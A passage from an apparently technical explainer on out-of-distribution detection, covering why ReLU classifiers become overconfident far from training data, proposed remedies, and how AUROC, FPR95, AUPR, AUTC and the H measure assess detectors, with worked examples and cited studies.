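Choosing a network by its MMC-out alone can mean choosing one that classifies poorly. In Tang, Du and colleagues' comparison of nine training methods on CIFAR-100, a method called CCUs, which uses noise images as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, had the lowest MMC-out on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its MMC-out was 0.457, compared with 0.563 for ordinary training. But the CCUs network misclassified 50.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training, and its MMC-in was 0.564 rather than 0.830.

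### Why confidence grows far from the data

Temperature cannot correct a network's confidence on inputs far enough from the training data. This follows from a theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks. In each of a network's linear regions, the raw output for class k is ⟨v(k), x⟩ + a(k), where v(k) is a list of weights, a(k) is a constant, and ⟨v(k), x⟩ is the sum of the input's values weighted by v(k). If no two classes have identical weights in any region, then for almost every input x, the confidence on αx approaches 1 as the scaling factor α grows.

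The proof has four steps:

1. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In this last region, the raw output for class k is α⟨v(k), x⟩ + a(k), which changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. The class with the highest rate eventually has the largest output, and its lead over every other class keeps growing in proportion to α.
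4. The confidence is 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−lead)], where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1.

The assumption about weights rules out two classes whose scores grow at the same rate in every direction, so that they always share the probability. Two classes with different weights can still tie for the highest rate in some directions, but these are a vanishingly small share of all directions, which is why the result holds for "almost every input".

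Suppose there are ten classes and the top class leads each of the others by exactly α. The confidence is 0.23 at α = 1, 0.94 at α = 5 and 0.9996 at α = 10. A temperature of 100 would divide the leads by 100, but the confidence would still reach the same values once the input had gone 100 times as far. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

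Confidence also stops measuring distance from the decision boundary once it is close to 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that an input at distance d from the boundary then gets practically the same score as one at 10d. At confidence p, the slope of the confidence with respect to the top raw output is p(1 − p), which is less than 0.01 when p is 0.99. Entropy goes to 0 in the same way, so using it instead doesn't avoid the problem.

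Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theorem to inputs in which only one value grows. This matters for data such as medical records, where a single extreme measurement can make a patient unlike those in the training data. They also covered ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and proved that under similar conditions confidence, predictive entropy and mutual information approach fixed values.

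When the predictions of several networks are averaged, confidence can settle at a level below certainty. If six out of ten networks end up giving one class a probability of 1 and the other four do the same for another class, the averaged confidence settles at 0.6 and the entropy at 0.67, however much further the input moves. Uncertainty would be appropriate here, but its level would depend on which classes the networks happened to predict and would no longer grow with distance.

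Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each training example x(l) contributes a term to the output for class k:

z(k) = Σ w(k, l) exp(−γ ‖x − x(l)‖²)

The exponential shrinks quickly with the distance between x and the training example, at a speed set by γ. Far from all the training examples, every raw output is close to 0, so the softmax gives every class a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies:

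r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

Here A is the largest difference between two classes' weights, added up over the training examples. With γ = 1, A = 10 and ten classes, a distance of 2.16 is enough to bring every probability within 0.01 of 0.1.

### Scaling up noise

Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images for the MNIST network and for networks trained on three other datasets, using 10,000 images per network. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained by their own method, ACET, to give uniform predictions on noise. The table gives the median scaling factor that produced 99.9% confidence, and the share of images still above 95% confidence after Hein and colleagues cut pixel values back to the valid maximum.

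| Training data | Ordinary: median factor | Ordinary: above 95% in valid range | ACET: median factor | ACET: above 95% in valid range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Even ACET networks eventually became 99.9% confident, as the theorem predicts, because ACET changes the training but not the ReLU architecture. The distance at which this happened varied greatly. On CIFAR-100, ACET did not change the median factor, but it removed every case of high confidence within the valid range.

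Because pixel values have a maximum, we can't infer a classifier's confidence on letters or house numbers from the theorem alone. The noise images in the second half of the test are valid but very strange. Multiplying uniform noise by 28.1 pushes about 96% of its pixel values to the maximum, which leaves an almost white image.

The theorem applies more directly to data without a fixed maximum. For example, if someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, one value becomes a thousand times too large, as in Ulmer and Cinà's version of the theorem.

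### Attempts to remove the effect

Many researchers have tried to lower confidence on unfamiliar data through training. ACET does this with noise images, each altered to make the network as confident as possible. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's MMC-out on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but MMC-out was still 0.764 on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are much more like the training data. Tang, Du and colleagues instead train on artificial images that mix features of several classes. Their CIFAR-10 network had an MMC-out of 0.648 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.860 for ordinary training. Its test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52%, although they describe the method as not sacrificing accuracy.

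Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, attribute overconfidence to the complexity of the networks. They reduced it by training smaller networks to imitate larger ones, and reduced it further by removing some ReLU operations. This can help with realistic images, but the theorem still applies, because a network with fewer ReLUs is still linear on each region, and one with none would be linear everywhere.

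In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture instead. They added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its raw output depends on the squares of the values in the network's last hidden layer, while the outputs for the ordinary classes depend on the values themselves. When the values become large, their squares grow faster, so the extra class gets the highest output. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every input direction in a ReLU network, and that in any network with this extra class, the confidence in an ordinary class can't approach 1.

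One test of the method used noise multiplied by 10,000, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar inputs. Ordinary networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of this noise as familiar, and networks with the extra class accepted none. Another method, which models the density of the data, also accepted none. But on more realistic unfamiliar images, its digit classifier accepted 47.7%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary network. Fixing a classifier's behaviour far from the data can therefore leave it worse than an ordinary network on the images it is more likely to receive.

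An extra class also changes what MMC means. The probabilities of the ordinary classes no longer have to sum to 1, so the largest of them can fall below 1/K. But if MMC includes the extra class, a high MMC-out could mean that the classifier has correctly rejected the inputs.

Newer networks also often differ from the ones in the theorem by using GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the extension isn't automatic. They measured a GELU network and found that it diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit keeps growing in only one direction and flattens out towards zero in the other.

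The other difference is layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, so multiplying the input by a large factor has little effect on the later layers. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the raw outputs bounded, which prevents the confidence from approaching 1. Batch normalization, which rescales by statistics from the training data, does not guarantee this for inputs far from that data.

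Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on a squared-error loss bounds the network's expected output for every input. In their experiments with finite networks, the outputs levelled off outside the training data with layer normalization and kept growing without it. However, a bounded output can still produce a very confident prediction. With ten classes, confidence reaches 0.9996 when one class's output exceeds every other class's by 10.

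## What does AUROC show, and what does it hide?

MMC-in and MMC-out are separate averages, so they don't show how often a letter gets a more uncertain prediction than a digit. AUROC measures exactly this. It treats the classifier as a detector of unfamiliar data. One picks an uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy or 1 minus the confidence, and flags every input whose score is above a threshold t. With OOD inputs as the "positive" class, the detector has two rates:

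- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake.

The TPR and FPR are both 0 when the threshold is too high to flag anything, and both 1 when it is low enough to flag everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

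### From entropy curves to the ROC curve

A detector with threshold t accepts every input with an entropy of t or less. The height of the cumulative entropy curve at t gives the share it accepts, F_out(t) for OOD inputs and F_in(t) for ID inputs. It flags the rest, so the two rates are:

TPR(t) = 1 − F_out(t)

FPR(t) = 1 − F_in(t)

In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) write the ROC curve this way for any score meant to separate two groups. You can draw the ROC curve from the two entropy curves, but you can't recover the entropy curves from it, because the ROC curve doesn't show the entropy at each point.

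In the example of the four digits and four letters, the digits had entropies of 0.08, 0.31, 0.54 and 1.55, and the letters had 0.20, 1.27, 1.99 and 2.26. Lowering the threshold past each value in turn gives these points:

| Threshold | Letters flagged (TPR) | Digits flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.99 to 2.26 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1.55 to 1.99 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 1.27 to 1.55 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
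| 0.54 to 1.27 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.31 to 0.54 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.20 to 0.31 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Below 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up by 1/4 whenever the threshold passes a letter and right by 1/4 whenever it passes a digit. The area under it consists of four columns, one per digit, each 1/4 wide. Their heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, so the area is 0.75.

The height of each column is the share of letters with a higher entropy than that digit. Two letters are above the digit at 1.55, three are above the digit at 0.54, three are above the one at 0.31, and all four are above the one at 0.08. That makes 12 of the 16 possible pairs, which is again 0.75. For smooth curves, where f_in is the density of the ID entropies, the same argument reads:

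AUROC = ∫ [1 − F_out(t)] f_in(t) dt = P(OOD entropy > ID entropy)

If a digit and a letter have the same entropy, the curve moves diagonally up and to the right. The diagonal cuts that part of the column in half, so a tie counts as one half.

Two test sets of 10,000 images each make 100 million pairs. Instead of comparing every pair, we can sort the inputs by score and add up the ranks of the OOD inputs. In the example, the letters have ranks 2, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 22. Subtracting 10, the smallest possible sum for four inputs, gives the 12 pairs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that this is the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon statistic, from a much older test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

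The height of the ROC curve above the diagonal is TPR minus FPR, which is the vertical gap between the two entropy curves. The difference in mean entropy and the AUROC add up the same gaps with different weights:

mean OOD entropy − mean ID entropy = ∫ [F_in(h) − F_out(h)] dh

AUROC − 1/2 = ∫ [F_in(h) − F_out(h)] f_in(h) dh

The difference in mean entropy weights a gap between the cumulative curves by how much of the entropy axis it covers, while AUROC weights it by how many in-distribution (ID) inputs fall there. If nearly all the ID digits have entropies below 0.1, AUROC depends almost entirely on the gap in that narrow range, which is hard to see on the plot and adds little to the difference in means.

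AUROC can also distinguish the two classifiers that shared an MMC-out of 0.55. If both give every digit a confidence of 0.99, the one that gives every letter 0.55 has an AUROC of 1, while the one that gives half the letters 0.10 and the other half 1.00 has an AUROC of 0.5.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to be more certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) report an example in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of tests for medical images. They trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, then showed it robotic kidney surgery on pigs. When the network predicted "Grasper", its average confidence was 79% on the familiar videos and 94% on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used only its probabilities or raw outputs had an average AUROC of 33.7%, so in about two thirds of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar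 image, the unfamiliar image had the lower uncertainty. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 66.3%, but this requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar images will get higher confidence.

### Only the order matters

Now suppose that a second classifier has these confidences:

| | Confidences | MMC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.999, 0.995, 0.990, 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Letters | 0.997, 0.970, 0.940, 0.920 | 0.957 |

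The four digits get higher confidence than 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the four letters, respectively. That is 12 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But MMC-out has risen from 0.57 to 0.96. A person who checks every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 would catch three of the first classifier's four mistakes on letters and none of the second's.

The second classifier's confidences are the first's divided by ten, plus 0.9. This calculation keeps the confidences in the same order, as does any other that always gives a larger result for a larger number. Such calculations can't change AUROC, because it depends only on which confidence in each pair is larger.

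This explains how Hendrycks and Gimpel could get an AUROC of 99% for their digit network against images of uniform noise, although the network's average confidence on the noise was 83%. A detector with a well-chosen threshold could easily separate the noise from the digits, but a user who read the 83% as the probability of a correct answer would be badly misled. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable and imprecise, rates an AUROC of 90% or more as excellent and 80–90% as good, but these ratings apply only to the ranking.

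AUROC also ignores whether the classifier's labels are correct. A digit counts as familiar even if the classifier gets it wrong, so a network's AUROC can fall because it is rightly unsure about a badly written digit. Risk–coverage curves take the classifier's errors into account.

### How temperature can change the order

With two classes, temperature can't change how inputs rank by confidence. Each confidence is 1 / [1 + exp(−gap/T)], where the gap is the difference between the two raw outputs, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at any temperature.

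With three or more classes, confidence depends on several gaps. Suppose the top output leads the other two by 1 and 10 on a familiar image, and by 2 and 2 on an unfamiliar one:

| Temperature | Familiar image, gaps 1 and 10 | Unfamiliar image, gaps 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.452 |

The unfamiliar image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1, and the familiar image has the higher confidence at 4. At a temperature of 1, the familiar image's confidence depends almost entirely on its gap of 1, because the exponential of −10 is almost zero and a gap of 10 therefore has about the same effect as a gap of 20. At a temperature of 4, the larger gap has more influence. As the temperature rises further, the order increasingly depends on the average gap, which is 5.5 for the familiar image and 2 for the unfamiliar one.

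Real images can follow this pattern. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) show the raw outputs of a CIFAR-10 network for a photograph of a dog. The output for "dog" was close to the one for "cat" but far above those for vehicles. An unfamiliar photograph also had one large output, but its other outputs were close together. They found that raising the temperature improved detection up to about 100 but made little difference beyond that.

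Their detector, ODIN, uses a high temperature and also changes the image very slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. This change tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on crops of ImageNet photographs, ODIN raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. They chose the temperature and the size of the change using 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset, an advantage a real user would not have.

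The temperature for this pair of datasets was 1,000. At that temperature, a network whose top output leads the other nine by 20 has a confidence of only 0.102. MMC-in and MMC-out would both be close to the minimum of 0.1, so judging by MMC, the network would seem to be almost guessing on both kinds of image. But ranking the images by their slightly different confidences still separates the two kinds almost perfectly.

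Changing the temperature does not always improve the AUROC. Gutbrod and colleagues tested it on three medical tasks, choosing temperatures by the usual calibration method. The AUROC on near-OOD data rose from 55.90% to 56.05% for cell images in three classes and fell from 50.16% to 48.73% for surgical instruments. For brain scans, it stayed at 53.50%. That network had only two classes, healthy and Alzheimer's disease, so temperature could not have changed its AUROC.

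### FPR95

AUROC is the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1. Most users would want only a small part of this range, since a detector that wrongly flags 60% of familiar inputs is rarely useful. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, usually defined as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is 1 minus the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

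A good AUROC does not guarantee a good FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, using its confidence as the score:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Crops of ImageNet photographs | 82.0% | 66.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.3% | 99.2% |

The noise has the higher AUROC, but the detector accepts nearly all of it. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would accept only 95%. This happens because most of the noise images had lower confidence than 95% of the familiar photographs, but almost none had lower confidence than the least certain 5%. A user who can reject at most 5% of familiar photographs would therefore catch almost none of the noise.

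The FPR95 threshold is more practical than one chosen for the best result on each test, because finding it requires only familiar data. But FPR95 describes only one point on the ROC curve. Two detectors with the same FPR95 can have very different false positive rates when their thresholds are set to accept 99% of familiar inputs.

The name FPR95 is also ambiguous. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID inputs as the positive class and others OOD inputs. If OOD inputs are positive, a 95% true positive rate means the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, and the FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags at that threshold.

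The two versions of FPR95 can give very different numbers for the same predictions. Suppose 90% of the letters have higher entropy than every digit, and the other 10% have lower entropy than every digit. The AUROC is then 0.90. The threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts the 10% of letters with low entropy, so the usual FPR95 is 10%. To flag 95% of the letters, the detector has to flag half of the low-entropy ones, which means flagging every digit too, so the other FPR95 is 100%.

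AUROC does not depend on which class is called positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if one swaps the positive class and reverses the sign of the score, every pairwise comparison keeps its result. The stated convention for FPR95 can be misleading. Gutbrod and colleagues say that they treat OOD inputs as positive, but they compute the rate at the threshold that correctly accepts 95% of ID data, which is the usual FPR95 with ID as positive.

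### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The TPR depends only on OOD inputs and the FPR only on ID inputs, so the ROC curve stays the same whether OOD inputs make up half of the data or a thousandth. But the usefulness of an alarm depends on this share, called the base rate.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 1% are OOD:

- There are 100 OOD inputs, and the detector flags 95 of them.
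- There are 9,900 ID inputs, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are right. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, as in many tests, 95% of the alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to cut its FPR from 5% to just under 1%.

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall is the TPR. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUPR, can be computed by ranking the inputs from most to least uncertain and averaging the precision at each OOD input. In the example, the letters rank first, second, fourth and seventh, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and the AUPR is 0.83.

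If each digit were replaced by 99 digits with the same entropy, letters would make up 1% of the inputs. The AUROC would still be 0.75, but the last two precisions would fall to 3/102 and 4/301, and the AUPR would drop to 0.51. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the base rate, here 0.01.

The effect is large in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to sort news stories into six subjects, then tested it on a set in which 4.5% of the stories were about two other subjects. The AUROC was 92% and the AUPR was 56%. When they tested their digit network, 80% of the inputs were unfamiliar images, of five kinds. The AUROC was almost the same, at 91%, but the AUPR was 98%. These base rates reflect the sizes of the datasets, not how often such inputs would appear in use. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without its base rate, and for a particular application it is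 more useful to calculate the precision directly, as above, from the two error rates and the expected share of unfamiliar inputs.

### Is precision–recall area better for rare events?

Many researchers believe AUPR is better than AUROC for comparing models whenever one class is rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as a reason for reporting AUPR. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the claim is wrong. With a language model's help, they searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that people often make the claim without a citation or cite papers that don't argue it.

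Their first theorem puts the two measures in the same form. Take the score of each positive input in turn as the threshold t, and average over them:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all inputs flagged at t]

AUPR differs from AUROC only in dividing by the share of inputs flagged, apart from a factor for the share of negatives, which is the same for every model on a given test. Few inputs are flagged at strict thresholds, so AUPR puts more weight than AUROC on false alarms among the highest scores.

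The second theorem concerns pairs of neighbours in the ranking that are in the wrong order. Correcting any such pair raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPR more if the pair is near the top of the ranking. The example has two of these pairs, and one can correct either of them. AUPR-Out treats the letters as positive and AUPR-In treats the digits as positive:

| | AUROC | AUPR-Out | AUPR-In |
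|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.750 | 0.830 | 0.771 |
| After swapping the digit at 1.55 with the letter at 1.27 | 0.813 | 0.893 | 0.804 |
| After swapping the digit at 0.31 with the letter at 0.20 | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

The letter at 0.20 is the most dangerous mistake in the example, because the classifier labelled it as a digit with a confidence of 0.97. Moving it up improves AUPR-In the most and AUPR-Out the least. AUPR-In is therefore the more useful measure for a researcher who worries about confident mistakes on unfamiliar data, although AUPR-Out sounds like the measure for catching unfamiliar inputs.

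McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance alone. AUROC suits comparing models with no particular use in mind. AUPR suits cases where false alarms are a serious problem, for example when a hospital has only enough staff to check a few of the highest-scoring inputs. When missing a positive case is the greater harm, mistakes at low scores matter most, and AUPR gives them the least weight however rare the positives are.

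They also warn that AUPR can favour groups with higher base rates. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly changed the ranking to improve either AUROC or AUPR. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally, but improving AUPR helped the 5% group much more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. If two hospitals share a detector and one of them receives unfamiliar scans far more often, choosing the detector by AUPR-Out could favour that hospital in the same way.

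The base rate still matters. The 16% in the calculation above is a problem for whoever has to answer the alarms, and AUROC doesn't show it. McDermott and colleagues' result is about which model to prefer, and a model with a higher AUPR on a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs doesn't necessarily have higher precision at a base rate of 1%.

### How far apart are the scores?

An AUROC of 100% means that some threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but the scores on either side of it may be far apart or almost touching. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that this difference matters to anyone who has to choose a threshold before seeing the unfamiliar data. If the scores almost touch, a slightly wrong threshold will either flag many familiar inputs or miss many unfamiliar ones. They illustrate this with nine imaginary detectors in three groups. Detectors in the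 same group have the same AUROC to four decimal places but very different histograms.

Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses) against the threshold. It is 0 if every ID input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, and 0.5 if the scores don't distinguish the groups.

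The areas have a simple meaning. By the same argument with stacked bars that gave the mean entropy, the area under the FPR curve is the mean score of the ID inputs, and the area under the FNR curve is 1 minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. If the score is 1 minus the confidence, this gives:

AUTC = [1 − (MMC-in − MMC-out)] / 2

With this score, AUTC is just the difference between the two MMC values on another scale. It is 0.35 for the first classifier in the example and 0.49 for the second, whose confidences are all above 0.9, so it reflects the difference that AUROC does not.

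But AUTC also has the MMC's weaknesses. The second classifier's confidences are a rescaled version of the first's, so subtracting 0.9 from them and multiplying by ten would improve its AUTC from 0.49 to 0.35. The detector would still make the same decisions once the user rescaled the threshold too. Raising the first classifier's temperature to 2 worsens its AUTC from 0.35 to 0.40 without changing the order of its confidences. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations. They add that it gives both kinds of error equal weight, and that it rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a calibrated score would be in between.

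They tried the measure on two detectors for CIFAR-10 networks, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is designed to preserve the distances between inputs inside the network, and its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. The last two columns show the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar ones.

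| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | SNGP: AUROC | ODIN: AUTC | SNGP: AUTC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 99.1% | 97.4% | 33.6% | 26.4% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 99.1% | 35.2% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 99.1% | 40.4% | 18.3% | 50.9% | 5.0% |

On the last two datasets, SNGP is better by every measure. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC, but SNGP has the better (lower) AUTC. At the same rate of false alarms, ODIN missed less than a third as many of these images as SNGP, so here AUROC, unlike AUTC, ranks the two methods in the same order as the error rates.

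Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested whether AUTC predicts how much a detector's error rates depend on the threshold. They set a second threshold using CIFAR-100 images, which raised the false alarm rate to 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP. For each detector, the miss rate changed most on the dataset where that detector had its worst AUTC. The pattern did not hold between detectors on Tiny ImageNet, where SNGP's miss rate fell by 10.9 points and ODIN's by only 3.8, although SNGP had the better AUTC.

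Distances between scores are meaningful only if the scale is meaningful. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the familiar scores, such as the one that accepts 95% of them, avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change which inputs are accepted. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold alongside any summary measure, which is better advice than using the AUTC. They want researchers to set this threshold on familiar data or a separate set of unfamiliar images and then keep it for every OOD dataset, since a deployed detector can't use one threshold for house numbers and another for scenes.

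### Does AUROC weigh errors consistently?

Hand's objection is about the relative harm of the two kinds of error. In the FPR95 example, the detector gives 10% of the letters a lower entropy than every digit. A detector that instead gives 10% of the digits a higher entropy than every letter has the same AUROC, 0.90. The first can catch 90% of the letters without a false alarm, and the second can catch all of them if it also flags 10% of the digits. With 100 letters among 10,000 inputs, the second detector catches 10 more letters but raises 990 false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a letter is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

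The ROC curves of these two detectors cross, and people have long known that AUROC can mislead when this happens. Hand argues that there is a deeper fault, which is present even when the curves don't cross. Let q be the share of OOD inputs, and let a false alarm cost 2c and a miss 2(1 − c), where c is between 0 and 1. The expected loss per input at threshold t is:

loss(t) = 2c(1 − q)[1 − F_in(t)] + 2(1 − c) q F_out(t)

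The factor of 2 makes the loss equal to the error rate when both errors cost the same. The argument then has four steps:

1. For any given c, a sensible user picks the threshold with the smallest loss. If the curves are smooth, this is the threshold at which the probability that an input with that score is OOD equals c.
2. Usually nobody knows c in advance, so one averages the smallest loss over a range of plausible values.
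3. Suppose one chooses these values by picking inputs at random and taking, for each, the probability that an input with its score is OOD. The average loss is then 4q(1 − q)(1 − AUROC).
4. The probabilities in step 3 come from the detector's own scores, so each detector is averaged over a different range of costs.

If a detector's scores nearly always imply a probability close to 0 or 1, ranking it by AUROC amounts to assuming that one kind of error is far worse than the other. If another detector's scores imply probabilities around 0.5, ranking it by AUROC amounts to assuming that both errors are about equally bad. But the harm from accepting an unfamiliar scan depends on the patient and the hospital, not on the detector. Hand compares ranking detectors this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers.

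Hand's replacement, the H measure, averages a detector's smallest possible loss over a range of relative weights for misses and false alarms, using the same range for every detector. The score is how much lower this average is than for a detector that can't separate the groups. In 2009 Hand suggested a default range centred on equal weights. In 2012 Hand and Anagnostopoulos changed the default for problems with a rare class. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the most likely weighting in their version makes a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

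Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the mathematics but reject the first step. They consider it too optimistic to assume that users always find the best threshold, since the best one on the validation data may not be the best on new data. Suppose instead that the user picks a random input and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are, and that all values of c are equally likely. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the expected loss is:

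1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2

The range of costs is now the same for every detector, and a higher AUROC still always means a lower loss. At an AUROC of 0.75 the loss is 0.375. Even a perfect detector has a loss of 0.25, because a random threshold is often bad. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a small variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve. They consider Hand's default range of costs at least as arbitrary as treating all costs as equally likely.

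Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, concede that this interpretation is correct, but they think its assumption about thresholds is unrealistic. It makes a threshold that flags 90% of inputs as likely as one that flags 1%. Nobody screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would want to flag 90% of the population. They also ask why anyone who chooses thresholds without regard to costs would average over many of them, when a single threshold could minimise the loss for the average cost.

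The reply is persuasive for detectors of rare unfamiliar inputs, where only a small part of the ROC curve matters in practice. It is less persuasive when AUROC is used to measure how well a score ranks inputs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call AUROC a valid measure of separability, and Flach and colleagues describe the ranking probability as independent of the model. Most papers on unfamiliar data report AUROC in that sense, but readers can be misled if they use it to decide which detector to install. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later made the user's method of choosing a threshold part of the evaluation. They advised comparing expected losses under the method that fits what the user knows about misclassification costs. A hospital that can have doctors check 5% of its familiar scans already knows its threshold, so it should compare detectors by how many unfamiliar scans they miss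 at that threshold.

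## When do the measures disagree about which classifier is better?

MMC-out and AUROC often put classifiers in the same order. Kristiadi and colleagues found this in 2019 when they trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST and tested them on the notMNIST letters:

| Method | MMC-in | MMC-out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound density network | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.993 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 0.959 | 0.504 | 0.977 |
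| Variational matrix Gaussian | 0.938 | 0.507 | 0.964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.970 | 0.740 | 0.862 |
| Noisy K-FAC | 0.949 | 0.744 | 0.848 |

The variational matrix Gaussian and noisy K-FAC are both Bayesian networks that learn a normal distribution over each layer's weights, but they use different training algorithms.

MMC-out and AUROC rank all six methods identically. MMC-in gives a different order, with the deep ensemble second and the variational matrix Gaussian last. The methods differ by only 0.040 in MMC-in but by 0.314 in MMC-out, so AUROC depends mostly on their confidence on letters. MMC-in still has a small effect. The normalizing flows and the variational matrix Gaussian have almost the same MMC-out, but the flows are more confident on digits and put 2.3% of the digit–letter pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.6% for the variational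 matrix Gaussian.

In a compound density network, the weights are random. A small auxiliary network for each layer computes their average and spread from the layer's input, so the weights can vary more for some images than for others. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the weights have the same distribution for every image. Kristiadi and colleagues drew the weights 100 times for each prediction and averaged the results.

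They trained two versions, one by maximum likelihood and one in which the auxiliary networks are themselves Bayesian. The entropy curves show a trade-off. The maximum-likelihood version was the most confident of all the methods on digits, but less uncertain about letters than the Bayesian version. Only the Dirichlet prior network, which the table leaves out, was more uncertain about letters than the Bayesian version.

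The differences were less clear when Kristiadi and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and tested on upside-down images of the same kind. The compound density networks were competitive with the other methods but did not stand out. It is also less obvious that a classifier should be unsure about these images, because turning a shirt upside down doesn't change its correct label.

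### Training networks to be unsure about noise

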